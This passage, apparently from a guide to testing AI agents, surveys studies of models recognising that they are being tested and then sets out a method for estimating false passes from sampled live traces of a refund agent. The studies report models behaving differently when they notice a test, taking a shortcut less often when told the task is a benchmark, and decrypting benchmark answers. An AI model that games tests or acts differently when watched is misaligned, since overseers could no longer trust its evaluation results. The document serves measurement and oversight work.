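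These figures show how well models can recognise tests when asked. Without being asked, a model may not consider whether it is being tested, or may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI results showing that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests when asked afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Between the two models, unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A team that searched traces for "this is a test" would have concluded that recognition had become rarer.

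Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier could use internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into text. The text suggested that Claude recognised a test on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In a test of destructive actions, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned being tested in those runs. The tool sometimes invents details, so these percentages are approximate.

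Tests built from real conversations seem to be the hardest for a model to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed traffic as a test, close to the 5.4% for real traffic, but it labelled almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with an added line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative, but it raises the possibility that some models' low cheating rates on purpose-built tests partly reflect the models recognising the test.

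A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a benchmark of difficult web searches and decrypted the benchmark's answers.

Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios from its report on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). More recently, Anthropic reported that such recognition appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit's results.

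The shop can run its own comparison by giving the refund agent the same requests with and without a line saying the conversation is a test. If the agent verifies customers more often with the line, its ordinary test results may overstate how often it does so in real use. If the line makes no difference, the agent may still have recognised the test both times. The shop should also compare replayed chats with hand-written ones that make equivalent requests.

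### Estimating false passes from live traces

The most direct way to find out how much a pass means is to check live conversations that passed:

1. Run every check that doesn't need an invented customer on a month of live traces. The identity check qualifies, but Ana's original assertion doesn't, because it applies only to her order.
2. Have people read the traces that failed, and a random sample of those that passed. Take a larger share from groups where failures are more likely or more harmful.
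3. Remove personal details that the reviewers don't need, and hide the checks' verdicts. Ask two people to label each trace against the contract, and include some traces already known to be good or bad to measure the reviewers' own errors.
4. Calculate the false-pass rate for each group and weight it by the group's size.
5. Trace each new kind of failure to a clause, then write an assertion for it.
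6. Draw a new sample after the next change to the agent or its checks.

false-pass rate = passing conversations that break the contract ÷ all passing conversations

Suppose the shop has 10,000 refund conversations in a month, and 200 fail a check. It suspects a problem with orders that came in several parcels, so it reads more of those. The numbers are invented:

| Group | Conversations | Read | Breaches found | Estimated breaches |
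|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed a check | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Passed, several parcels | 500 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Passed, one parcel | 9,300 | 200 | 2 | 93 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 172 | 343 |

About 193 of the 9,800 passing conversations broke the contract, a false-pass rate of 2.0%. The checks caught 150 of an estimated 343 breaches, or 44%. They also raised 50 false alarms, and the team should examine whether these came from faulty tests like those found in OpenAI's audits.

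Reviewers found 22 breaches in the 300 passing conversations they read. The sample contains far more multi-parcel orders than normal traffic does, so the raw figure of 7.3% needs weighting before it can be reported as the false-pass rate.

The estimate for single-parcel orders is weak because it rests on two breaches. At 95% confidence, the true number of breaches could be from about 11 to 330. Reviewers who wrongly failed 1% of good conversations would report about two breaches in 200 even if there were none, so someone else should check both. The multi-parcel estimate is more precise, at roughly 60 to 150.

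A trace can also look correct when the agent has failed, and the failure may come to light only later, for example when the real owner of an account complains about a refund to an impostor. The shop should match complaints, disputed payments and repeat contacts with the original conversations. It can write new tests from these cases, but it shouldn't add them to the random sample, because people don't complain about every failure.

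Suppose the 20 multi-parcel breaches have the same cause. The shop has decided to count the 30 days from the last parcel, but the agent counts from the first and refuses refunds that are due. The earlier example of an order in two parcels now becomes an assertion:

```
Situation:  A verified customer's $80 order came in two parcels, on
            1 June and 9 June. The customer asks for a refund on 5 July.
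Must hold:  the refund ledger shows exactly one new refund, of $80,
            for that order.
```

The team should confirm that the current agent fails this test and the corrected one passes. The test should also include a request made on 12 July, 33 days after the last parcel, so that an agent can't pass by refunding every multi-parcel order.

The team can then turn the rule into a check that compares each refusal in the live traces with the date of the last parcel. Running the check on the whole month should find the other 80 or so customers the agent wrongly refused, and the shop can pay them.

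Reviewers' criteria can change as they read, so if a reviewer objects to something that no clause covers, such as pressure to keep the goods, the contract's owner should decide whether to add one. Some faults, like OpenAI's goblins, show up only in how often something happens, so the team should also compare the agent's monthly rates of refusals, apologies and handovers.
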